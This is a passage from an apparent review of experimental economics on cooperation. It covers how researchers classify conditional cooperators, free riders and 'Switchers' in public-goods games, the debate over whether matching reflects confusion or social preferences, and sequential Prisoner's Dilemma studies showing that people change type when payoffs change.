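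Many experiments have no contribution tables and record only what each person gave in each round. The simplest way to find types in such data is to fit a straight line to each person's contributions as a function of what the others gave in the previous round. Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson (2025), in *Cooperation in the face of disaster*, state the rule for an endowment of 20. A person whose line lies entirely below 10 tokens is a free rider, and one whose line lies entirely above 10 is an unconditional cooperator. A person whose line slopes upward and crosses 10 is a conditional cooperator. Anyone else is unclassified.

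Among the Swedish and Filipino participants in an ordinary 20-round public-goods game, 60 per cent were conditional cooperators, 24 per cent unconditional cooperators and 11 per cent free riders, with 5 per cent unclassified. The 60 per cent is close to Thöni and Volk's 61 per cent, but the two rules classify different people as conditional cooperators. Under the slope rule, someone who always gives 40 per cent of what the others gave is a free rider, because she never gives more than 8 tokens. Someone who gives 12 tokens plus a quarter of what the others gave is an unconditional cooperator under the same rule, although she gives more when they do. This helps to explain why unconditional cooperators are very rare in contribution tables but make up about a quarter of this sample.

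The line also depends on what a person experienced. If the others always give about 15 and she does too, her record contains almost no evidence of what she would do if they gave 3. In a variant where groups that gave too little risked losing their earnings, Luistro Jonsson and Jonsson found 56 per cent unconditional cooperators and only 36 per cent conditional ones. Participants were assigned to the variants at random, so differences between variants reflect the game rather than the people. Some researchers allow for uncertainty about the line. *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity*, for example, simulates 100 slopes and intercepts for each person and calculates the probability that she belongs to each type.

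A mixture model also assigns probabilities. The researcher writes down a few types in advance, each with a formula for what such a person would contribute, and usually allows for trembles. The computer then looks for the shares of each type that make the observed contributions most probable. For one person, that probability is

Σ_k p_k × Π_t f_k(g_t),

where p_k is the share of type k in the population and f_k(g_t) is the probability that someone of that type would contribute g_t in round t.

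For example, suppose that a quarter of people are free riders, the rest are exact matchers, and everyone trembles a fifth of the time, picking a whole number from 0 to 20 at random. A player gives nothing after a round in which the others gave 6 on average. A free rider would do this with probability 0.8 + 0.2/21, or 0.81, and a matcher with probability 0.2/21, or 0.01. The chance that this player is a free rider rises from 25 to about 97 per cent. If the others had given nothing, both types would have been equally likely to give nothing, and the estimate would have stayed at 25 per cent. Once contributions in a group have fallen to zero, further rounds add little evidence about its members' types.

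### Switchers

Mixture models can find only the types that the researcher has thought of, and everyone else ends up as noise or in a residual group. Hausladen and colleagues argue that these residual groups are too large to ignore and may contain a type that nobody has modelled. They pooled 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in games of 7, 10, 20 and 30 rounds, and grouped people by the pattern of their decisions over the rounds.

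Hausladen and colleagues use dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses two paths to find the alignment with the smallest total difference. Suppose one player gives 20, 20, 0, 0, 0 and another gives 20, 20, 20, 20, 0. Compared round by round, they differ by 20 tokens in two of the five rounds. Dynamic time warping aligns the first player's two high rounds with the second player's four, so the distance between them is zero. Hausladen and colleagues apply this measure to each person's contributions together with the average of the others in her group.

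The method finds similar behaviour in groups that collapsed at different times, but it also discards information. Of two players with similar paths, one may have been reacting to a free rider, and the other may have planned all along to defect in the last round. Hausladen and colleagues acknowledge that similar paths can have different motives.

In the ten-round games, which 362 people played in groups of four, they settled on six clusters:

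- free riders, who contribute almost nothing throughout;
- "Switchers", who alternate between high and low contributions;
- threshold switchers, who start near the maximum and then drop abruptly to free riding, at any point in the game;
- people who start high and decline gradually, with most full defection near the end;
- unconditional cooperators, who keep giving in groups that do not;
- consistent cooperators, who keep giving in groups that also give.

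These clusters describe a person and her group together, so none of them consists simply of conditional cooperators. Someone who matches others exactly could be classed as a consistent cooperator in a cooperative group and as a decliner in an uncooperative one.

Hausladen and colleagues then fitted a second model to each cluster using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make people's choices sensible. The model assumes that a person has one of two hidden "intentions" in each round, each with its own rewards, and switches between them with fixed probabilities. The researchers named one intention cooperative and the other defecting after seeing which went with high contributions. In the alternating cluster, the estimated chance of switching was about 50 per cent in every round.

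Across all the games, a cluster counted as Switchers if the correlation between successive rounds was below 0.15, the chance of changing intention was above 35 per cent, and the probability of the cooperative intention crossed one-half more than about once in four rounds. In total, 628 people, or 21.4 per cent, were Switchers.

| Length of game | Players | Group size | Switchers |
|---|---|---|---|
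| 7 rounds | 1,110 | 10, 40 or 100 | 456 (41%) |
| 10 rounds | 362 | 4 | 123 (34%) |
| 20 rounds | 498 | 3 to 5 | 49 (10%) |
| 30 rounds | 968 | 4 | 0 |

The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which experiments were pooled. Almost three-quarters of the Switchers come from seven-round games with unusually large groups, and without those games their share is 9.4 per cent. Hausladen and colleagues suggest that people explore at first and settle down when they have more time. That is plausible, but the games also differed in other ways. For example, some of the 20-round games included punishment. If the explanation is right, the first ten rounds of the 30-round games should contain many Switchers, which would be easy to check with the same data.

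The evidence for a large residual group is also weaker than it looks, because the figures Hausladen and colleagues cite from earlier work, 18.5 to 32 per cent, measure different things. The 32 per cent comes from *Identifying types in contest experiments*, by Fallucchi, Mercatanti and Niederreiter, which studied contests, not public-goods games. A figure of 24 per cent, from Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), concerns a decision problem that people solved alone. The 18.5 per cent, from a mixture model by Bardsley and Moffatt (2007), is the probability of a random choice at the start of the game, not a share of people, and it fell with experience.

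The remaining figure, 21.2 per cent, is for the clustering of contribution tables by Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy. It is the sum of the 16.5 per cent in the "various" group and the 4.7 per cent who gave most or all of their tokens whatever the others did. But the "various" group already included the 4.7 per cent, so the share who fit no type is 11.8 per cent. This is the comparison's only usable estimate of that share for public-goods games.

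The Switchers may still be real. When Hausladen and colleagues repeated the clustering on random subsamples, the groups came out much the same, and it is fair to describe some participants as alternating between high and low contributions. It is less clear that their intentions change. Someone who tossed a coin each round to decide between giving a lot and giving little would also show no correlation between rounds and a 50 per cent chance of switching. The model predicted the Switchers' choices much less well than those of free riders or consistent cooperators, and their average silhouette index was 0.00, so on average they were no closer to their own cluster than to the next one.

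The evidence for two intentions is mixed as well. Adding a second intention improved predictions of unseen data, but it also raised the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lower values are better, so by that standard the model with a single intention is preferable, and it leaves nothing to switch between. Contribution tables from the same people could help to settle this, because someone deciding by coin toss would be unlikely to fill in an orderly table.

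Hausladen and colleagues advise partners to be patient with brief defections, since Switchers often return to cooperating. Patience would mainly help by keeping the group's conditional cooperators from cutting their own contributions in response to a defection that has an even chance of ending in the next round. It is unlikely to make the Switchers more generous, because their contributions were only weakly correlated with those of others (0.14, against 0.41 for everyone else).

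## Playing with computers: is conditional cooperation a preference or a misunderstanding?

The rules for classifying contribution tables all assume participants knew that matching others cost them money. Someone who misunderstood the payoffs could fill in the same table as a conditional cooperator out of self-interest. She might believe that a token in the project pays her back only if the others contribute too, as in a business that needs several investors. To earn as much as possible, she would then enter little where the others give little and a lot where they give a lot.

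Experimenters can test whether conditional cooperation is a preference or a misunderstanding by replacing a player's groupmates with computers. She knows that a program chooses the other three contributions and that nobody collects the other three shares of the project. She still loses 0.6 of each token she contributes, but her contribution now helps nobody. If she understands this, she has no reason to contribute, even if she normally cares about equality, kindness or the group's total earnings.

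Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002) compared the ordinary public-goods game with a version played with computers. Subjects contributed 28.6 per cent of their tokens when playing with computers and 52.8 per cent when playing with people. If giving to computers measures confusion, and people are equally confused in both conditions, confusion accounts for about 54 per cent of ordinary contributions.

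### The same types with machines

Two later papers, *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (Ferraro and Vossler, 2010) and *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016), reported experiments in which people filled in the contribution table for computer groupmates. In both, about half were conditional cooperators and the other types appeared in much the same proportions as in Zurich, although everyone had answered control questions beforehand. Ferraro and Vossler found that confused subjects take other players' behaviour as a cue, and that repeating the game does not remove the confusion. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that people who misunderstood how to maximise their income cooperated more.

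These experiments had only 40 and 72 participants, and compared their tables with those that other people had filled in for human groupmates. In *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022) therefore had 845 people at the University of Lausanne fill in the table twice, once for human groupmates and once for computers. Each computer picked its contribution at random from 0 to 20, and participants had to click a button confirming that they were in a group with the computer only.

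| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entry, out of 20 tokens | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
| Exact matchers (included above) | 10% | 8% |
| Free riders | 10% | 17% |

Of the 845 participants, 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both people and computers, and 9 per cent gave nothing to either. Only 7 per cent matched people's contributions and gave computers nothing, as a fair-minded person who understood the game should.

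That last figure somewhat understates social motives. The classification depends mainly on the shape of a participant's contribution table, so someone who gave computers half as much as they gave people would count as a conditional cooperator with both. But the average entry fell by only 0.8 tokens, which suggests that few people made such large cuts.

Laziness does not explain the result either. The experimenters filled in 0 on every row of the table in advance for 64 participants, so anyone who wanted to give nothing could leave it unchanged. With computer groupmates, 45 of the 64 still changed the entries and gave up money to contribute.

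The 65 per cent are not necessarily selfish. A participant who wrongly believes that matching others' contributions will earn her more money will enter the same numbers whether or not she cares about them, so her table is not evidence for or against a preference for fairness.

The main alternative explanation to confusion is social habit. People may have learned to match others in daily life, where doing so usually serves them well, and may apply the same rule to a machine without considering whether it makes sense. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin cite a study in which participants who said they had treated computers like people also gave computers more. They reply that confused people would also base their choices on their groupmates, human or not. They add that a habit strong enough to be misapplied to computers could be misapplied just as easily in a one-shot game with anonymous strangers,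 which is also unnatural.

This reply counts against the claim that the table reveals a considered wish for fair outcomes, but much less against using tables for prediction. Someone who matches machines by habit will presumably match people by habit too, and the downward spiral in the Zurich explanation requires only that people match imperfectly, for whatever reason.

### Learning from earnings

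If many people start out confused, contributions should fall as they discover that contributing loses them money. Burton-Chellew and West defend this account, called payoff-based learning. Ordinary experiments cannot easily separate it from conditional cooperation, because players usually see both their own earnings and what the others gave. When the others give little, a player also earns less, so she may be reacting to either.

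In *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) put 616 people into fixed groups of four for nine rounds, with the Zurich payoffs. Depending on their group, players saw the others' contributions, their own earnings, both, or nothing after each round.

A player who understands the game and sees the others' contributions learns nothing more from seeing her own earnings. If she gave 10 tokens and the others gave 20 between them, she can work out that she earned 20 − 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22. If contributions fell faster in groups that also saw their earnings, that would therefore suggest that people had not understood the payoffs.

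| Players saw | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | about 1.0 |
| The others' contributions | 53 | 1.9 |
| Their own earnings | 40 | 3.6 |
| Both | 40 | about 3.4 |

Contributions fell faster when players saw their earnings, by about 1.5 points a round when they could already see what the others gave. This is good evidence that some of the decline comes from learning about payoffs. A defender of conditional cooperation might reply that seeing their earnings makes people think about money without teaching them anything.

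Burton-Chellew and Guérin also conclude that seeing the others' contributions has a negligible effect, but their data do not establish this. The estimated decline in contributions nearly doubles, from 1.0 to 1.9 points a round, when players see what the others contribute. With only 21 groups in the comparison, the true effect could be anywhere from a slightly slower decline to one that is 2.2 points a round faster. Conditional cooperation could therefore still explain a substantial part of the decline.

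Each participant also made one decision with computer groupmates before the nine rounds and another afterwards. At first 82 per cent gave something, and the average contribution was 41 per cent of the endowment. Afterwards the average was between 27 and 35 per cent, depending on what the players had seen, and it fell most among those who had seen their earnings. Falling expectations about other people cannot explain this change, because the computers chose at random both times.

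At the end, participants said whether a player who wants to maximise her earnings in a single round of the game should let her contribution depend on what the others contribute. The correct answer is no, but only 25 per cent chose it. People who answered wrongly had been more likely to give to the computers, as the confusion account predicts.

But that misunderstanding cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 153 people who answered the question correctly, 105 had given something to the computers before the nine rounds, and 75 still did so afterwards, shortly before answering. Some may have guessed the right answer from the four options. Others seem to have known that their groupmates' choices were irrelevant to their earnings and given anyway, which fits a social habit better than a mistake about the payoffs.

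Burton-Chellew and Guérin also asked 568 of the participants what had motivated them with human groupmates. Of these, 54 per cent chose making as much money as possible, 6 per cent making more than others, 28 per cent avoiding unequal outcomes, and 12 per cent helping the group even at their own expense. No money depended on the answers, and participants may have described themselves too favourably. Even so, 40 per cent reported a social motive, far more than the 7 per cent who matched people's contributions and gave computers nothing.

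### Can better instructions remove the confusion?

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, tried to minimise confusion before measuring cooperation. They repeated a modified version of the 2016 experiment with more training and required participants to pass a quiz before continuing. They then asked how much a participant should contribute to earn the most in a one-shot game in which the other members give 30 tokens in total. In the first experiment 2.5 per cent answered wrongly, and in the second 4 per cent did. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the distribution of types also differed. Wang and colleagues concluded that social preferences, rather than confusion, play a crucial role in games between people.

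Two letters in the same journal, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, disputed this. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Wang and colleagues had also asked the 2016 experiment's question about whether the best contribution in any one round depends on what the others contribute. In the second experiment, 74 per cent of participants got it wrong, although all of them had passed the quiz.

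The two questions test different things, because someone can work out that she should give nothing when the others give 30 and still believe the answer would change if they gave 5 or 60. Strømland and colleagues suggest another possibility, that some subjects think their own contribution can influence the others within the same round, as if the others moved later. Wang and colleagues think the 2016 question is not directly relevant to understanding the game.

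The phrase "any one particular round" might have made some people think about later rounds, in which generosity could raise their earnings, but Burton-Chellew and Guérin found almost the same failure rate when they asked about a game played for only one round. It is harder to exclude the possibility that hurried readers answered a different question. A player's earnings do depend on what the others contribute, and some may have thought they were being asked about that.

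Strømland and colleagues also cite a 2017 experiment by Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström with 2,042 participants. About 40 per cent gave the wrong answer to a question much like the one that almost all of Wang and colleagues' participants answered correctly, although both groups had passed quiz questions. The confused participants also divided into types differently from the others. Wang and colleagues had found no significant link between types and answers to the 2016 question, but their test included only 72 people.

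The other letter, *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024), criticised the design. Wang and colleagues credited their ten control questions and feedback with removing confusion, but had no comparison group with fewer questions and less feedback. Fosgaard and Wengström prefer a paid six-item test that covers what is best for the group as well as for the individual. Using that test, they found substantial confusion about both, and the amount changed when the instructions described the game as taking from the project instead of giving to it. They also noted that participants in the computer condition still contributed substantial amounts.

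Wang and colleagues responded in *Reply to Strømland et al.* (2024) and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024). In both titles they argue that researchers should not use confusion to explain cooperation, and in the first they add that researchers should minimise it instead. That is sensible advice for designing an experiment, but it doesn't settle how much confusion there was in existing ones.

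Both sides have trouble explaining the contributions to computers. If the training worked, misunderstanding cannot explain them, and Wang and colleagues suggest that social norms may be the main motive. But the same norms presumably also raise contributions to people, so those contributions can't all reflect concern for other people's welfare. If the training failed, the figures of 2.5 and 4 per cent greatly understate the confusion, and the gap between contributions to people and to computers is the only clear evidence of social motives in the result.

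Asking participants whether they understood the task is no substitute for testing them. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 per cent reported that they had not fully understood it, but people who are wrong about the payoffs are usually unaware of their mistake.

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, took the more direct approach of telling some participants which choice would earn them the most. They recruited 93 students in Munich for a three-person game with a marginal return of 0.5. About half read standard instructions. The others also read that contributing nothing maximises a player's own income whatever the others do, that contributing everything maximises the group's income, and that anyone who gives more than the others ends up earning less than they do.

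Conditional cooperators made up 67 per cent of the informed students and 60 per cent of the rest. Only 8 of the 45 informed students gave nothing in any row. Granulo and colleagues conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation.

If the students understood what they read, this is strong evidence for a preference, since most of them chose to match others after learning that it would cost them money. But the extra paragraph did not significantly improve their answers to the control questions, so they may not have learned much from it. The experiment was also small. By the paper's calculation, it could reliably detect a fall in unconditional contributions only if it was from 9.2 tokens to about 5.4. The actual fall was 1.2 tokens, and the experiment could easily have missed a real effect two or three times as large.

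### Matching a meaningless number

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, avoided computer groupmates because participants may wonder who collects a computer's earnings. They used only people who received real money as groupmates, and varied the meaning of the average in the contribution table.

In the experiment, 191 students in Prague each filled in four tables, in varying order, with 10 tokens and a marginal return of 0.75. In one table, the average was what the groupmates had chosen to give. In another, the groupmates had to contribute what three outsiders had chosen, so a high average did not show that the groupmates were kind. In a third, the computer set the groupmates' contributions at random, so there was nobody's behaviour to imitate. In the last, the average came from three random numbers unrelated to anyone's contribution.

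| The average refers to | Possible reasons for matching | Extra tokens given per token of average | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groupmates' own choices | Reciprocity, conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| Outsiders' choices | Conformity, dislike of inequality, confusion | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| Random contributions by groupmates | Dislike of inequality, confusion | 0.440 | 52.9% |
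| Unrelated random numbers | Confusion | 0.322 | 40.8% |

Each step down the table removes one reason for matching, so the fall in the third column measures how much that reason contributed. Reciprocity accounts for almost nothing, conformity for about a tenth and dislike of inequality for about a quarter. The remaining two-thirds is confusion in a broad sense, which includes anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence a decision. The calculation assumes that the effects of these reasons are additive, so the shares would be different if, for example, people who dislike inequality are also less prone to anchoring.

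Some students may not have noticed that the last table was different. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore ran the first and last tables again with 120 new participants, each of whom filled in only one. This time they told participants explicitly that the average in the last table had no connection with their groupmates' contributions, and quizzed them. People who saw the meaningless average still responded to it 59 per cent as strongly as others did to a real one. Among those with perfect quiz scores, the figure was 45 per cent.

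Participants might also have raised their entries because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Katuščák and Miklánek use estimates of such effects from other experiments to calculate that this could explain at most 22 per cent of the response to the meaningless numbers.

Neither extreme position fits these results. Roughly half of the matching in a standard table is probably not a response to other people, so counting conditional cooperators from tables overstates how many people are willing to pay for fairness. But matching became much weaker when the average had nothing to do with other people, which shouldn't happen if matching is entirely an artefact. A supporter of the habit explanation could say some participants match without examining what the number means. The second experiment made it harder to match in this way, and the response to the meaningless number was only slightly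 weaker.

### Matching only where it helps

If conditional cooperators are confused, they should keep matching others' contributions even when a change in payoffs makes matching foolish. Fallucchi and colleagues tested this in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* by having 148 people at the University of East Anglia fill in tables for the Zurich game and for three variants in which giving some tokens is the selfish choice.

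In the simplest variant, each further token a player keeps is worth less than the one before. The thirteenth kept token is worth 43p and the fourteenth 37p, while a token in the project always pays every member 40p. A selfish player therefore keeps 13 of her 20 tokens and gives 7, whatever the others do. Suppose the others give 3 on average. If she matches them, she earns 48p less than she would by giving 7, and each of the others earns £1.60 less.

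A person who matched out of confusion or a habit of copying would give 3. The typical strong conditional cooperator, who had matched others one-for-one in the standard game, gave 7. When the others gave more than 7, she matched them again, although this cost her money and benefited them.

The pattern was similar in the other two variants, where the selfish choice falls or rises as the others contribute more. When it falls, from 9 tokens to 4, the contributions in the typical table first decrease and then increase. Only 4 of the 148 people systematically made choices that hurt everyone in all three variants.

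This result is hard to explain by confusion, because people would have to read the payoffs correctly when the others give little and misread the same payoffs when the others give a lot. However, the result covers only the strong conditional cooperators, who made up 27 per cent of the sample. Another 22 per cent were weak conditional cooperators, whose choices were much more scattered. In two of the three variants, they did not differ detectably from people who maximised their own earnings.

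Participants also had unusual help from the screen, which showed what each token was worth to every member if it went to the project and to the player if she kept it. Unconditional contributions in the standard game were lower than in the Zurich experiments, and strong conditional cooperators gave 6.1 tokens rather than 10.2. Clearer payoffs may have removed some mistaken contributions, although the proportion of strong conditional cooperators was not significantly lower than in Zurich.

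Fallucchi and colleagues favour an explanation based on a social norm. A player who gives less than the others' average pays a psychological cost of

ρ × (others' average − own contribution)²,

where ρ is the strength of the norm for her, and pays no such cost if she gives more. In the standard game, falling one token short earns her 0.6, so she matches exactly if ρ is greater than 0.6. When the others give less than her selfish choice, the norm has no effect and she simply maximises her earnings. They reject dislike of inequality as an explanation because people who hated earning less than others would hold back when the others gave little.

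Katuščák and Miklánek, by contrast, found that dislike of inequality was the most important social motive. The two findings may be compatible, because Katuščák and Miklánek attribute to dislike of inequality any additional matching when the computer sets the groupmates' contributions, and someone who follows a rule of never giving less than the others might also match in that situation.

The norm explanation makes no clear prediction about computers. Fallucchi and colleagues describe strong conditional cooperators as people who match others' contributions only when doing so raises the group's total earnings. Giving to computers never does, so by that description they should give computers nothing. But the formula has no term for the group's earnings, so it predicts that a person who accepts the computers' average as a norm will match it. To test which is right, the same people would have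 to fill in a table with computer groupmates.

### What counts as confusion

Further experiments could settle part of this dispute. The most useful one would combine two existing designs. It would tell people plainly that giving nothing maximises their income, check that they understood, and then have them fill in tables for both people and computers. If misunderstanding causes the matching, it should disappear from both tables. If people want fair outcomes, it should disappear only from the computer table. If it is a habit or an internalised norm, it should remain in both. Granulo and colleagues call for a related experiment that varies what people know about the computer's program.

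A player might know that contributing a token costs her 0.6 and that the computer gains nothing, yet match its contribution anyway because matching is what she does. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin class such behaviour as confused or irrational, because no consistent preference explains paying for an outcome that benefits nobody. Wang and colleagues would say that she is following a social norm. No experiment can decide between these labels, because the two groups could agree on everything she knows and does and still report different amounts of confusion.

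Why people match others' cooperation does not affect predictions for a single round, but it does over several. Someone who matches because she has misread the payoffs should stop once she sees what it costs her, while someone who wants fair outcomes should continue as long as others do. Habit probably lies in between, since people can unlearn it, but not necessarily within ten rounds. The conditional cooperators in Trento who became free riders are therefore more likely to have been matching out of confusion or habit than out of a settled preference for fairness.

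## Eight sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas: the same person changes type when the payoffs change

Someone who matches others' cooperation because she wants fair outcomes may still care how much she gives up by doing so. If the reward for defecting rises far enough, she may defect, and an experimenter who had classified her as a conditional cooperator would now classify her as a free rider, although her preferences had not changed. Testing this requires a game in which the experimenter can change how much players give up by cooperating, and little else.

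The sequential Prisoner's Dilemma suits this purpose because the second mover already knows her partner's move. As Ghidoni and Suetens note in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*, she faces no strategic uncertainty, so she cannot be mistaken for a free rider merely because she expects her partner to defect. If the pair meet only once, she also has no future earnings to protect, just as in the last round of a repeated game.

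A contribution table also removes the influence of beliefs, but raising the marginal return from 0.4 to 0.5 both reduces the contributor's net loss per token from 0.6 to 0.5 and increases what each other member receives from 0.4 to 0.5. In the sequential dilemma, the experimenter can change the second mover's gain from defecting without changing the first mover's loss.

A second mover can face two situations and has two possible responses to each, which gives four strategies:

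| Strategy | If the first mover cooperates | If the first mover defects |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator | Cooperate | Defect |
| Free rider | Defect | Defect |
| Unconditional cooperator | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Mismatcher | Defect | Cooperate |

### Eight prices for the same choice

Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) had American workers on Mechanical Turk play eight sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas, and 106 of the 138 finished (*The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*). Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2022) added 143 students from the University of Nottingham (*Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*).

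Mutual cooperation earned each player 500 tokens in every game. Depending on the game, a second mover who defected on a cooperator earned 600 or 800 and left the first mover with 20, 40, 90 or 180, while mutual defection earned each player 200 or 400. Before each game, subjects answered eight control questions about its payoffs. They then chose a move as first mover and a response to each possible first move, and learned nothing about the other person's choices until the end. One randomly chosen game counted for payment.

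The online workers chose conditional cooperation 38 per cent of the time and the students 37 per cent. Free riding was more common, at 45 per cent for the workers and 53 per cent for the students. But more than 70 per cent of each group changed strategy at least once. Only 13 per cent of the workers and 10 per cent of the students cooperated conditionally in all eight games, while 13 and 19 per cent always free-rode.

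When the reward for defecting rose from 600 to 800, the share of conditional cooperators fell by about 9 percentage points on average among both workers and students. When the second mover's defection cost the first mover more, the share rose by about 6 points among the workers and 7 among the students. All 16 comparisons between pairs of games point in the expected direction, but only six are statistically significant.

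Playing eight games in a row may have drawn participants' attention to the differences in payoffs. An earlier experiment by Clark and Sefton, which Gächter and colleagues cite, avoided this by giving different people different payoffs, and doubling the temptation payoff also reduced conditional cooperation. But the doubling also meant that mutual cooperation no longer gave the pair the highest total earnings, so some second movers may have had a different reason to defect.

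The online workers also became about 1.6 points less likely to cooperate conditionally with each successive game. They had seen no results, so neither disappointment with others nor learning from earnings can explain this. Some of the switching to free riding in Trento may also have come from answering the same question repeatedly. The students showed no detectable trend of this kind.

### One preference, two labels

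Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's 1999 model shows how a fixed preference can produce different types. It assumes that people dislike unequal outcomes. When a player is ahead, each token of her lead reduces the outcome's value to her by β tokens.

Suppose the first mover has cooperated. If the second mover cooperates too, both earn R and the outcome is worth R to her. If she defects, she earns T, her partner earns S, and the outcome is worth T − β(T − S). She therefore cooperates if

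β > (T − R)/(T − S).

If the first mover has defected, the second mover would earn less and fall behind by cooperating, so she defects. The payoffs determine whether she is a conditional cooperator or a free rider.

A second mover with β = 0.3 cooperates if defecting would pay her 600 and leave her partner with 90, because she values that outcome at 600 − 0.3 × 510 = 447, less than the 500 from cooperating. If defecting would pay her 800 and her partner still 90, she values it at 800 − 0.3 × 710 = 587, so she defects. She stops cooperating when T, her payoff from defecting, reaches about 676, where T − 0.3 × (T − 90) = 500.

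How a person is classified can also depend on how much her partner loses. Someone with β = 0.4 who could earn 800 by defecting would defect if that left her partner with 90, because defecting would then be worth 516 to her. If it left her partner with 20, defecting would be worth 488, and she would cooperate.

The eight games, ordered by the β that cooperation requires, compare with the actual choices as follows:

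| Second mover's reward for defecting | First mover left with | Smallest β for cooperation | Conditional cooperators, online workers | Conditional cooperators, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 600 | 40 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 600 | 90 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 600 | 180 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 800 | 20 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
| 800 | 40 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
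| 800 | 90 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 800 | 180 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

The shares of conditional cooperators fall roughly as the model predicts, but the model explains only a small part of the switching. If everyone followed the rule without error, anyone who cooperated in the last row would cooperate in all the others. About 28 per cent of subjects would then be conditional cooperators throughout, more than twice the actual figure. Only about a fifth would switch, because the shares range from about 28 to 48 per cent.

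Much of the remaining switching is probably inconsistency that would occur even if the payoffs stayed the same. The experiment did not repeat any game, so it cannot show how much. Baader and colleagues cite a study by Gächter, Kölle and Quercia in which 34 per cent of subjects in one version of a public-goods game, and 41 per cent in another, had changed type four months later, although the payoffs had not changed. The figure of more than 70 per cent is good evidence that one label describes a person badly, but it does not measure how many people respond to incentives.

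### Caring about the partner, or making mistakes

Selfish people who make mistakes could also produce the pattern in the table. Mistakes are likely to be more common when they cost less, so a selfish second mover would cooperate by accident more often when defecting gains her only 100 tokens than when it gains her 300. Mistakes could even explain the effect of the first mover's loss, because S is also what the second mover gets if she cooperates with a defector. When S is lower, that mistake costs her more, so she is less likely to make it and more likely to look like a conditional cooperator.

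Baader and colleagues designed a second experiment to separate the two explanations. In a Nottingham laboratory, 97 second movers each played 64 games with varying payoffs. They decided only how to respond to cooperation, and a first mover's defection automatically led to mutual defection. In 16 of the games, defecting on a cooperator paid only 400, so even a selfish second mover should have cooperated.

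Second movers defected only 3 per cent of the time when the reward for defecting was 400, but they cooperated fairly often when it was 600. If they were selfish and only making mistakes, they should have chosen wrongly about equally often in both cases, because cooperating earns 100 more than defecting at 400 and 100 less at 600.

This comparison is only suggestive, because the second movers chose in advance and their choice counted only if the first mover cooperated. If they thought cooperation was more likely in the games with a reward of 400, they would expect to lose more from a mistake there, even though their beliefs do not affect which response they prefer. Baader and colleagues therefore also asked subjects what they expected the other player to do.

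They then estimated, for each second mover, the weight she put on her partner's earnings, how random her choices were, and any general tendency to cooperate or defect. The weight plays the same role as β, because T − β(T − S) = (1 − β)T + βS. These choices therefore cannot show whether a person dislikes being ahead or cares about a partner who has less.

Twelve of the 97 second movers always chose whatever earned them most, and six always cooperated. The method cannot estimate weights for people whose choices are perfectly predictable. Excluding them and one outlier left 70 people, whose average weight was 0.41. The weight was significantly above zero for 64 of them, or two-thirds of the original 97. A model of selfish people who make mistakes correctly predicted 80 per cent of the 70 people's choices. Adding the weight raised this to 89 per cent, and the improvement remained after a penalty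 for the extra parameter.

These results favour models in which people care about how earnings are distributed. In the published version, Baader, Gächter and colleagues (2024) conclude that conditional cooperation results from how preferences and incentives interact, rather than being a fixed trait. Even the six who always cooperated need not have been following a principle regardless of cost. In the most tempting of the 64 games, where defecting earned 1,000 and left the partner with 180, a β above 0.61 is enough for someone to cooperate.

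The evidence against reciprocity, the wish to repay kindness, is weaker. Baader and colleagues reasoned that the kindness of cooperating depends on what mutual defection would have paid, so the weight a reciprocator puts on her partner's earnings should vary with that payoff. It varied significantly, at the 10 per cent level, for only four of the 68 people they could test, when chance alone would produce about seven. But in this test, a person who rewards every cooperative move equally would look the same as someone who simply cares about her partner's earnings. The second movers never chose a response to defection, so the experiment could not show whether they would have cared as much about a partner who had defected. Katuščák and Miklánek varied whether groupmates had chosen their own contributions, and also found almost no sign of reciprocity.

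### When players see only some of the earlier moves

A second mover's choice is easy to interpret because she sees everything her partner has done. Anwar, Georgalos and SenGupta (2025), in *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, studied players who see only part of the history. They tested a theory by Gallice and Monzón in which people move one after another, see only some of the earlier moves and don't know their place in the sequence. In this theory, even selfish players may cooperate in a game they play once, because each thinks that others may move after her and will cooperate only if they see her cooperate.

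In the experiment, 85 subjects played in groups of five. They cooperated 37.6 per cent of the time after seeing two cooperators, 38.8 per cent after seeing one and 44 per cent after seeing none. The last figure includes players who moved first. Players who moved third or later and had seen two defections cooperated 41.2 per cent of the time.

The theory depends on later players responding to what they see. These players cooperated at least as often after defection as after cooperation, so a selfish player who knew this would have had no reason to set a good example. Some players may still have been conditional cooperators, because others who did the reverse could have offset them in the averages.

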